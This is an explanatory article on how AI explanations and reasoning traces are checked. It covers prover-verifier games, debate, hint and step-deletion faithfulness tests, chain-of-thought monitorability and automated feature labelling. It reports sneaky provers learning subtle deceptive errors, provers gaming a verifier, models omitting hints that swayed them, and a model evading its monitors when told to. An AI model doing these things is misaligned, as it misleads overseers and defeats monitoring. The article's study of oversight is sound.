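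The best reply is that a checker can sometimes compare an explanation with its source instead of relying on its own knowledge. Goel and colleagues' judges had to assess answers from memory, so shared misconceptions led directly to shared mistakes. The verifier built by Mermigkis and colleagues was given the SHAP scores, and a false belief about geography won't affect a check of whether a paragraph lists ten scores in the right order. The researchers still used different models as explainer and verifier, as a precaution against shared errors. But access to the source doesn't guarantee an accurate check. The verifier that passed 200 of 209 flawed paragraphs was given the same SHAP scores as the one that rejected 182. Even the better verifier caught only 87 per cent of the explainer's natural errors, though it caught all the errors that the researchers planted.

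### Training against a checker makes explanations clearer, and not merely more persuasive

Developers can use a checker's verdicts to improve an explainer as well as to filter what it writes. The pipeline's retry loop does this on a small scale. Mermigkis and colleagues report that at least 63 of 65 flawed paragraphs eventually won acceptance, but an accepted paragraph can still be wrong, since even the best verifier let through about 13 per cent of flawed paragraphs. If an explainer kept submitting flawed paragraphs and each had that chance of acceptance, at least one would get through within ten attempts about three times in four. The verifier's feedback presumably improves the paragraphs, so the real figure should be lower. In full-scale training, though, a model makes a vast number of attempts, and each acceptance makes it more likely to repeat what it did.

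In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to improve the *legibility* of a model's explanations, which is how easily a reader or a weaker model can follow and check the reasoning. They first trained a model only to get the right answers to grade-school maths problems. It became accurate, but its solutions grew long, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

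The researchers then trained two models against each other. The *prover*, a large model from the GPT-4 family, writes solutions, and the *verifier*, a much smaller model, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. In each round, the verifier first trains on correct and incorrect solutions by provers from earlier rounds, and then the prover trains against the new verifier. The prompt for each problem assigns the prover one of two roles. In both, it should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but they should be correct in the *helpful* role and wrong in the *sneaky* role.

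If the verifier scores a solution above the average for its batch, the prover gains the difference when the solution fits the prover's role and loses the same amount when it doesn't. A convincing wrong answer therefore earns a reward in the sneaky role and a penalty in the helpful one. If the score is at or below average, the prover loses 1 point whether the answer is right or wrong. The next verifier learns from the sneaky solutions that fooled the previous one.

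Kirchner and colleagues aim for a pair of models with two properties. *Completeness* means the helpful prover writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them, and *soundness* means no prover of the same kind can get a wrong solution accepted. They consider an idealised game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and a prover could write any solution at all. They prove that this game has a stable outcome exactly when a pair with both properties exists. Real models only approximate these conditions.

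Over successive rounds, sneaky provers needed more training to find solutions that fooled the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and the contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they found its solutions as easy to check as the ones it wrote before training, and it solved substantially more problems. The prover was not trained on human reactions, so learning to write clearly for a small model had also taught it to write clearly for people.

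The sneaky prover improved too. Its early solutions had several obvious mistakes, while its later ones had a single subtle mistake, such as a wrong translation of a sentence into an equation. The contractors became worse at spotting these mistakes, although this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers say had design flaws. The same training therefore made honest explanations clearer and dishonest ones more deceptive. The prover learned to produce both only because the researchers had the right answer to every problem and could reward it according to its role.

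A variant shows what happens without that information. The researchers dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, which is close to how companies often train models on ratings. If training went on long enough, the prover typically learned to write wrong solutions that the verifier liked, and its accuracy fell below 20 per cent. Retraining the verifier on these failures delayed the collapse and sometimes prevented it for the length of the experiment, but the contractors showed no significant improvement in judging the solutions. (This was also a pilot study with flaws.)

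Training also worked only when the verifier was the right size, using between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, training became unstable, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of such a similar model, which would connect this result to the shared errors that Goel and colleagues measured.

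The helpful prover never became as accurate as the model trained only to answer correctly. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. Kirchner and colleagues suggest they may have overstated it, because they made the prover use the same text both to work out the answer and to justify it. Kim and Lee (2026) separate these two jobs in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They train one model to solve problems as accurately as possible and a second, the "translator", to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker model can check, without changing the answer.

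Using a translator could make checkable answers easier to produce, but it wouldn't show how the solver found them. A translator that replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's two pathways for 36 + 59 with the method taught in school would keep the answer and make it easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their work, since legibility in their sense lets a reader verify a solution while ignoring how the prover reasoned.

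*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two 2026 experiments that trained models through debate. Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker language model as judge. The debaters became more accurate at maths but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced this kind of exploitation compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. Together, the experiments suggest that training against a checker can improve accuracy without making the explainer honest, and that an opponent with an incentive to expose deception helps keep the explainer from exploiting the checker.

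### The chain of checkers ends in something sound

If a second model checks the first, someone still has to find out whether the second model is reliable. A third model could check it, but then the third model would need checking too. The chain has to end in something people can trust for another reason, such as a proof checker, a set of known answers or a person's own judgement.

In a talk titled *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, described the hope that every answer people rely on would trace back to something a human fully understood. Models would help people reach that understanding, and people would defer to them very little. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that a human judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are beyond the judge's own reasoning. It proposes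 that AI systems cooperate to resolve their disagreements, as people do in mediation, so that the result depends less on the human catching a mistake. But the systems could agree on something false, particularly if they share misconceptions.

Putting several checkers in a row doesn't remove the difficulty. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues modelled chains of weaker systems overseeing stronger ones. They used four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but in all four games the chance of successful oversight fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

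Debate experiments are the most direct test of whether a less able judge can end the chain. In most of the early ones, the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. In that setup, Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped human judges more than *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models also helped weaker model judges. But when the debaters had no hidden text, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. According to a review by Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

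Carro and colleagues ran a newer test with 507 human participants across five experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. The two copies argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

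The share of participants who chose the true statement rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. Consultancy produced no gain (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after). The gain from debate is statistically significant but smaller than it looks, because with only two options, participants who abandoned their first opinions and tossed a coin would have risen from 41 to 50 per cent. More than four in ten judges still chose the false statement after reading a debate. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions that the judges hadn't read a debate about, but that rise, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, could easily be due to chance.

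Model judges did not reliably improve after reading debates. When no one had first tried to give them false beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that drop might be due to chance. These judges knew much more about the topics than the human participants did, so they had less to learn from the debates and more room to be misled. Both models have successors, which may do better.

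Groups of human judges did best, starting at 45.8 per cent and reaching 65.3 per cent with a weighted vote. Larger panels of models brought no significant gain. When copies of the same model discussed a debate, minorities that began with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities that began with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the minorities with the right answer were more confident. The pattern reversed on panels of different models. Variety among the checkers therefore seems to help in discussion, although Goel and colleagues' results suggest that models with different names are more alike than one might expect.

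Mermigkis and colleagues ended their pipeline by reading and labelling 2,119 paragraphs themselves. This was feasible because each paragraph was short and its source was a list of scores. Without those labels, they would have had little reason to doubt deepseek-r1:14b, which accepted 97 per cent of the paragraphs that gpt-oss:20b wrote. That figure could easily have been taken as evidence that gpt-oss:20b almost never made mistakes.

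## Whether the stated reasoning is what produced the answer

Mermigkis and colleagues could consult scores, but nobody has a comparable list of what led a language model to its answer. To test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, researchers change something, run the model again and compare its behaviour with the reasons it gave.

### What a faithful explanation has to get right

An explanation implies that certain factors led to the answer. In these tests, a factor led to the answer if changing only that factor would have changed the answer. An explanation is less faithful the more it leaves out factors that led to the answer or includes factors that didn't.

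Suppose a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question about what causes the seasons, and the model correctly chooses the tilt of the Earth's axis. The researcher then asks again, adding that an astronomy professor believes the cause is the Earth's changing distance from the Sun. The model switches to that option and writes: "The Earth's orbit is an ellipse, so the planet is closer to the Sun for part of the year and receives more heat then."

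This explanation is plausible, since many people believe it. It isn't valid, because a change in Earth's distance from the sun would give both hemispheres summer at the same time. It is also unfaithful, because the professor's opinion changed the model's answer but the model didn't mention it.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in the stated reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to write reasoning traces. When a hint changed the answer, the trace acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

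Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. Young kept the cases in which the model switched to that option, and another model judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these 10,276 cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 per cent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale).

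Young also classified the same traces with a two-stage method, which gave 82.6 per cent. It first searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. If it found none, three other models voted. The two methods disagreed most about the hints that rely on social pressure:

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the two-stage method |
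|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The instructions to Sonnet 4 were stricter, requiring the reasoning to depend on the hint and not just mention it. Suppose the model in the seasons example had written, "The professor says distance, but let me check", and then argued from Earth's elliptical orbit. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge might not. Both verdicts are defensible, because the reasoning discloses the hint but misstates how much it mattered.

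Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), compares three ways of classifying these traces. Their overall rates spanned 12.9 percentage points. For the professor hints, agreement between classifiers was as low as κ = 0.06, where κ is the measure of agreement beyond chance that Goel and colleagues adapted for comparing models. This low figure may reflect a difference in standards more than random error. The two classifiers had acknowledgement rates of 97.3 and 53.9 per cent, and with rates that far apart, κ couldn't exceed about 0.06 even if the looser method accepted every case that the stricter one did.

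The choice of classifier also changes which models look trustworthy. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the two-stage method and seventh under Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1 scores 94.8 per cent under one and 74.8 per cent under the other, both far above the 39 per cent that Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the gap arose because the new hints were more explicit and the new judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model itself may have changed. Young didn't label any cases by hand, so we can't tell which classifier is more accurate.

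How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. According to Young, Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

These rates apply to the trace, which many users never see. Someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of final answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but the gap doesn't show that they single out hints for omission, because final answers usually leave out most of the reasoning.

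A model that acknowledges a hint has disclosed one influence, which a researcher planted. The rest of its stated reasoning may still be inaccurate or omit influences that nobody thought to test. The method can also wrongly count an explanation as misleading, because extra text in a prompt can change an answer for reasons unrelated to what the hint says. In that case, an accurate explanation need not mention the hint.

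### Deleting or corrupting the steps

Researchers use hint experiments to find influences that the stated reasoning leaves out. To find stated steps that didn't affect the answer, they alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023, cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes, rewording it or replacing it with meaningless filler. They found that the answer depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

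Suppose a model works out the total cost of four pens at £3 and two notebooks at £5. It writes that the pens cost £12 and the notebooks £10, for a total of £22. A researcher changes the cost of the notebooks in the reasoning to £12 and asks the model for the total. If it answers £24, it used that step. If it answers £22, it may have ignored the step, or it may have read it and corrected the mistake. The test scores these two cases the same, although a model that corrects the mistake deserves more trust than one that ignores the step.

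The simplest variant removes the reasoning completely. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, asked four models to solve 100 school maths problems with and without reasoning, and called the reasoning faithful when the two answers differed. By this standard, a model that can do an easy sum without reasoning is unfaithful however accurately it describes its method. Claude Opus 4.5's score also rose from 27 per cent with one attempt per problem to 89 per cent with five, which looks like a measurement error. Mehta tested every attempt separately, and making more attempts shouldn't change how much each depends on its reasoning.

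Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted reasoning one sentence at a time for 16 models on up to six tasks, including film reviews, school maths and medical exam questions. *Necessity* is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share of steps that produce the same answer when the model sees only that step and the question. They combine the two:

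score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose a model writes six steps. Two of them change the answer when removed, and one is enough on its own to produce the answer. The model's score is then 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28.

Most general-purpose models had a necessity below 18 per cent on film reviews and maths. GPT-5.4's was 0.1 per cent on film reviews, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 1.7 per cent on medical questions, though it answered 93 per cent of them correctly. o4-mini, which OpenAI trained specifically on reasoning problems, had a necessity of between 74 and 88 per cent on five of the six tasks and 24 per cent on the medical one. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write "decorative" reasoning, and that asking a model to justify each step doesn't help.

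Low necessity is weaker evidence that the stated steps are decorative than it seems, because the model still has the question after a step is deleted. If a model can classify a film review by reading it, deleting one remark about the review won't change its verdict. Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model had k separate routes to an answer, deleting a step could disrupt at most one of them, so necessity could be no more than 1/k. They calculate that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes to explain its necessity of 0.1 per cent, which is absurd. But they have the inequality backwards. If necessity is at most 1/k, then GPT-5.4 has at most 1,000 routes, and two are enough to bring necessity down to zero.

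The high scores for o4-mini have a different problem. Given a film review and a single step of its reasoning, it repeated its original verdict only 1.6 per cent of the time, although guessing between the two possible verdicts would match about half the time. Deleting one step while keeping the review supposedly reversed its verdict 88 per cent of the time. A likelier explanation is that the software often failed to find an answer in o4-mini's replies and counted each failure as a change. This would push necessity towards 100 per cent and sufficiency towards zero on any task, and the figures for maths (87.5 and 1.7 per cent) are almost identical to those for film reviews.

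During development, Basu and Chakraborty found a similar fault in their software, which was misreading the long replies Claude Opus gave when sorting news stories by topic. After they fixed it, necessity fell from 73 to 3.5 per cent. Faults of this kind make necessity look too high, so the low scores for general-purpose models are more credible than the high scores for o4-mini.

Basu and Chakraborty attribute the difference between models to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and receives rewards for good answers. But the developer of Grok-4 hasn't said whether it trained the model's reasoning mode this way. They classified it as not trained this way because of how it behaved in their tests, which makes the argument partly circular. They also cite a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness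 by 10 to 14 points.

The experiment may not have tested the reasoning that matters most. OpenAI doesn't release o4-mini's reasoning trace, so the deleted sentences must have come from its visible response. The model could also reason privately before writing that response and before answering each test prompt, and the researchers couldn't delete any of that reasoning.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

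Another way to test an explanation is to give it to a person or a second model and see whether it helps them predict how the original model will answer an altered version of the question.

In the seasons example, the researcher might change the professor's opinion to favour the phases of the Moon. A reader who believes the model's explanation about elliptical orbits will expect the model to keep distance as its answer. If the model switches to the Moon, the explanation has misled the reader. The researcher could also stipulate that the Earth's orbit is a perfect circle. The reader would then expect the model to abandon distance, but a model that was following the professor might keep it.

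The natural score is the improvement over what the reader could predict without the explanation:

gain = share predicted correctly with the explanation − share predicted correctly without it

The subtraction matters because a capable reader can often predict a model's answer by solving the problem. Someone who reads Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 will predict that it answers 94 to 36 + 58, and will probably be right. But the school method and the two pathways that Lindsey and colleagues found both lead to 94, so this sum can't show which describes the model. Only a question on which the two accounts predict different answers, such as a sum that the model gets wrong, can show that. The result therefore depends on which alterations the researcher chooses.

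This test avoids disputes about what counts as acknowledging a hint, because the researcher compares a reader's prediction with the model's answer. But a reader might misapply a faithful explanation, or predict well from a false one.

Researchers have also used prediction in training. Basu and Chakraborty describe a 2026 method by Hase and Potts, called counterfactual simulation training, which rewards a model for writing traces that let a second model predict its behaviour on altered questions. Persuasive wording shouldn't be enough to earn this reward, because it depends on what the model does. By contrast, Kirchner and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for a checker's approval learned to write convincing wrong solutions. But a model in counterfactual simulation training can earn more reward either by describing itself more accurately or by changing its behaviour to match its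 descriptions. Changing its behaviour would make its explanations more faithful without showing how it behaved before the training.

### Do the tests agree?

Two models appear in both Young's study and the step-deletion study, and the tests rank them in opposite orders. In Young's study, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9 per cent of the hints that changed its answers, the second-highest rate of the 12 models, while MiniMax-M2.5 acknowledged 73.1 per cent. In the step-deletion study, GPT-OSS-120B's necessity was 0.3 per cent on film reviews and 10.9 per cent on maths, compared with 37.1 and 28.4 per cent for MiniMax-M2.5. Basu and Chakraborty call Young's findings consistent with theirs because both studies found that a model's training matters more than its size, but they don't discuss the opposite rankings.

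The studies used different tasks and may have examined different text, since Young had access to the traces. Even on identical material, the tests could disagree without either being wrong, because a model can disclose every hint while writing steps that don't affect its answer, or use every step it writes and still fail to disclose a hint.

Deletion tests also give different results depending on how much reasoning they remove. On school maths problems, Mehta found that removing all of DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning changed 44 per cent of its answers, while Basu and Chakraborty found that removing a single sentence changed 3.6 per cent. The model probably needs to write something down for many of these problems but can recover from the loss of any one sentence. Reporting either figure as "the faithfulness of DeepSeek-V3.2" would mislead the reader.

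Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, try to measure the mismatch between the stated and actual structure of an argument more directly. For each step in a trace, they identify the earlier steps that logically support it. They then use the model's probabilities to measure how strongly it relied on those steps and how strongly it relied on others:

unfaithful share = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

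D₂ is the total reliance on steps that support the one being written, and D₁ is the extra reliance on steps that don't. If a model presents its total as the sum of £12 and £10, but its choice of total also depends on an earlier remark unrelated to the prices, D₁ goes up. Across maths and multi-step question answering, a larger unfaithful share in the final answer was associated with greater uncertainty, but its association with correctness was weak or inconsistent. A user can therefore infer little from a run of correct answers about whether the stated reasoning is faithful.

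This measure also has a gap, because it takes the question as given and measures reliance only on earlier steps. If a model takes its answer straight from the question and ignores its trace, the answer adds almost nothing to either D₁ or D₂.

### Monitorability

A complete account of a model's reasoning is so hard to verify that OpenAI has adopted a narrower goal. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines *monitorability* as the ability of a monitor, usually another model, to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. For example, a monitor can correctly predict whether a model cheated on a coding task even if the trace omits or misstates much else.

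A trace's usefulness to a monitor is different from its faithfulness, as extreme cases show. An empty trace makes no false claims but gives the monitor no evidence. A trace that says "the tests only cover three inputs, so I'll return those three answers" exposes the cheating, even if the rest of it is inaccurate.

OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some plant an influence, as in the hint experiments, and check whether the monitor can tell that it affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem, and check whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took. The rest check whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model exploited a flaw in the scoring. OpenAI calculates an overall score by multiplying the share of real cases the monitor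 catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 per cent and clears 80 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning trace did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could roughly match a larger model that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing power. Monitors did poorly on Scruples, a test of whether they can detect a model telling users what they want to hear. Two large reinforcement learning runs didn't noticeably reduce monitorability, but OpenAI cautioned that larger runs might.

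Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether the hint had affected its answer, also helped the monitor. It helped more when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up than when it saw only the reply. OpenAI concluded that models aren't forthcoming in their answers to users but reveal more in their reasoning traces.

Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor from its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. Most of the decline came from shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, which left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. The gap was smaller for longer traces.

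The gap remained on health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave what OpenAI calls an independent-looking rationale, the same failure Turpin and colleagues found in 2023. Yet Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did, so a monitor that saw only the answers performed better. Young found the opposite in open-weight models, whose traces revealed much more than their answers did. Readers therefore can't assume that either the trace or the answer always reveals more.

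Some of the differences came from the monitor's errors. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it mistook some of GPT-5.6 Sol's temporary workarounds for cheating, which lowered that model's score and made Astra look better by comparison. OpenAI could detect this because it had a separate grader's verdicts and reviewed cases by hand.

OpenAI also reported that Astra has much more control over what it writes in its traces and can sometimes escape detection by its monitors when instructed to. OpenAI still describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor and says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

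### Is a reasoning trace an explanation?

The hint experiments are based on the assumption that a trace should account for the answer, so leaving out a decisive influence counts as a fault. OpenAI instead describes the trace as a private space where a model can think without punishment. Training favours whatever text helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, whether or not it informs a reader. On this view, a trace is like a mathematician's rough working, and leaving out an influence is no more dishonest than not writing down a hunch.

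But people do use traces as explanations. Basu and Chakraborty point to European rules that require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. If a bank used a model's trace to explain why it had refused a loan, and the trace omitted the deciding fact, the explanation would mislead the applicant even if the model had generated the trace only to work out its answer.

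Baker and colleagues, in work that Young describes, argue that a trace can be very informative for monitoring even if it doesn't faithfully describe the model's computation. Their argument is persuasive for a company looking for signs of cheating, because the company can act on a single revealing sentence. It is much less useful to the loan applicant, who needs to know that the trace left out nothing decisive.

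Both uses depend on how much of the work a model has to do in writing. If a problem is too long to solve without notes, later steps must draw on what the model wrote earlier, so the trace has to contain at least some of what led to the answer. If the model finds the answer before writing anything, what it then writes played no part in finding it. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning. It cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks a model can complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long a person would need.

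Design changes could lead models to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported that several AI safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of "looped" Transformers in Astra, which let a model run its activations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes. They worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning, rather than that Astra's own reasoning had become harder to follow. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its traces. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping traces monitorable.

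## Machine-written descriptions of internal states, and the models that grade them

In the hint and deletion experiments, researchers change a question or a piece of written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. They can also examine the model's activations, which might reveal an influence that appears in neither the trace nor the answer, such as the professor's opinion in the seasons example. But each activation in Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open-weight model, is a list of 3,584 numbers that nobody can read directly. Models now write descriptions of what these numbers represent, and other models grade the descriptions. Readers can't check these descriptions against the activations the way they can check a summary against its source, so they rely heavily on the grades.

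### Features and their labels

A single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own. According to a widely held hypothesis, models represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each number contributes to many concepts at once. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns a long dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them:

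ĥ = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ + b

Here ĥ is the rebuilt activation, each w is one pattern, and b is a constant. Each z sets how strongly its pattern contributes, and nearly all the z's are zero for any one activation. The patterns are called *features*, and a feature is active when its z is above zero. Lindsey and colleagues traced features like these through a model's calculation of 36 + 59.

Training rewards the network for rebuilding activations accurately from few features. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this reward doesn't require a feature to mean anything to a person. Someone then has to work out what each feature represents. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, describe the usual method, which is to run the model over a huge collection of text, pull out the excerpts in which a feature is most active,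 and ask a language model what they have in common.

### Simulation scoring

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach to label neurons, the individual units of a network, in GPT-2, an early language model. They also introduced a way to grade the labels, now known as *simulation scoring*, which has three steps:

1. **Explain.** A language model sees excerpts marked with the neuron's activity on each word, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
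2. **Simulate.** A model that sees only the description predicts how active the neuron will be on each word of some text.
3. **Compare.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron responds to rain and storms but not to other kinds of weather, and two models describe it, one as "weather" and the other as "rain and storms". On five words, the predictions might look like this:

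| Word | Real activity | Predicted from "weather" | Predicted from "rain and storms" |
|---|---|---|---|
| storm | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| bank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rain | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| tea | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| snow | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The description "weather" scores 0.66, and "rain and storms" scores 0.997. The score depends on how well the simulator's predictions match neuron activity that the researchers have already recorded, so fluent wording alone doesn't raise it. The altered-question tests of reasoning use the same principle, but they check predictions against a model's answers instead of a neuron's activity.

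The grade depends on which text the researchers use. If the text doesn't include the word "snow", the two descriptions make identical predictions and both score 0.997. According to Šekrst and Geld, Bills and colleagues acknowledged that their score can't be used to distinguish a label that captures what a neuron does from one that captures something correlated with it, so a label with a high score may fail on different text.

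Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons with high-scoring labels responded to the text the labels described and to nothing else, and whether altering the neurons changed the model's behaviour as the labels implied. Even the highest-scoring labels had many errors, and they found little or no evidence that the neurons had the effects the labels suggested.

In 2025, as a control, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random internal settings, which had learned nothing from text. Automated methods labelled the resulting features and scored the labels about as highly as those for trained models. A random network still passes on patterns from the words it receives, and a label can predict those patterns well. A good score can therefore show that a feature tracks something in the input, but not that the model has learned a concept or uses it.

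Researchers have since applied automated labelling to millions of features, and some now use AI agents that propose a label, test it and revise it. Meng and colleagues note that labels can still be too broad, mismatch the feature's meaning or fail to tell similar features apart. They can also leave out what a feature does to the model's output, because the excerpts show only what makes it active. A feature that responds to "Dear" at the start of a letter might make the model write formally, but a labeller that sees only the excerpts would probably call it "letter openings".

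Meng and colleagues try to avoid the excerpts by training a model to write a label from the feature's pattern alone. They trained it on up to 48,000 existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection, after another model had filtered them for quality. A model then judged whether each new label agreed with the Neuronpedia label for the same feature. In the largest setup, with the most training examples, it found agreement for 56 per cent of 1,000 features sampled from the whole dictionary. As Meng and colleagues say, agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct, because the Neuronpedia labels are also guesses from excerpts. If Neuronpedia had "weather" for the neuron in the table, a new label that repeated the mistake would pass, and the better label, "rain and storms", might fail.

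### Descriptions that a second model turns back into numbers

A feature label has to fit every occasion on which the feature is active. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe individual activations instead. Their *natural language autoencoder*, developed at Anthropic, uses two language models adapted from the model under study:

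- The *verbaliser* receives an activation and writes a description of it in four or five snippets of text. The researchers insert the activation into a fixed prompt, at a position where the numbers for a word would normally go.
- The *reconstructor* reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it. It never sees the original. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that produced the activation, followed by a simple learned adjustment.

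Grading a description by how well the reconstructor rebuilds the activation is *reconstruction scoring*. Over many activations, the researchers report the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

In this formula, h is an activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E‖…‖² is the average squared distance between two activations. The denominator is the error of a system that ignores the description and always guesses the average. If that system has an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstructor would score 1. The researchers first scale all activations to the same length, so the score depends only on their direction.

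Training improves both models together. The reconstructor learns to bring its output closer to the original activation, and the verbaliser gets a higher reward when its description leads to a closer reconstruction. Training doesn't require correct descriptions, which nobody could supply because nobody knows what they are.

This reward does not require the descriptions to be readable, or even related to what the activation represents. A verbaliser that starts as a plain copy of the original model also writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with a *warm start*. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model would need to attend to in order to predict what came next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce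 activations from the lists. The FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 after the main training. The descriptions kept the style of Claude's lists.

During the main training, a *language penalty* lowers the verbaliser's reward when its wording drifts too far from what it would have written after the warm start. Šekrst and Geld explain that the penalty keeps the verbaliser from developing a code that only the reconstructor can decode.

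An early experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows why such precautions are necessary. In some runs without a warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE went up. The researchers later tested the finished systems for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was probably using the ordinary meaning of the text.

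### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

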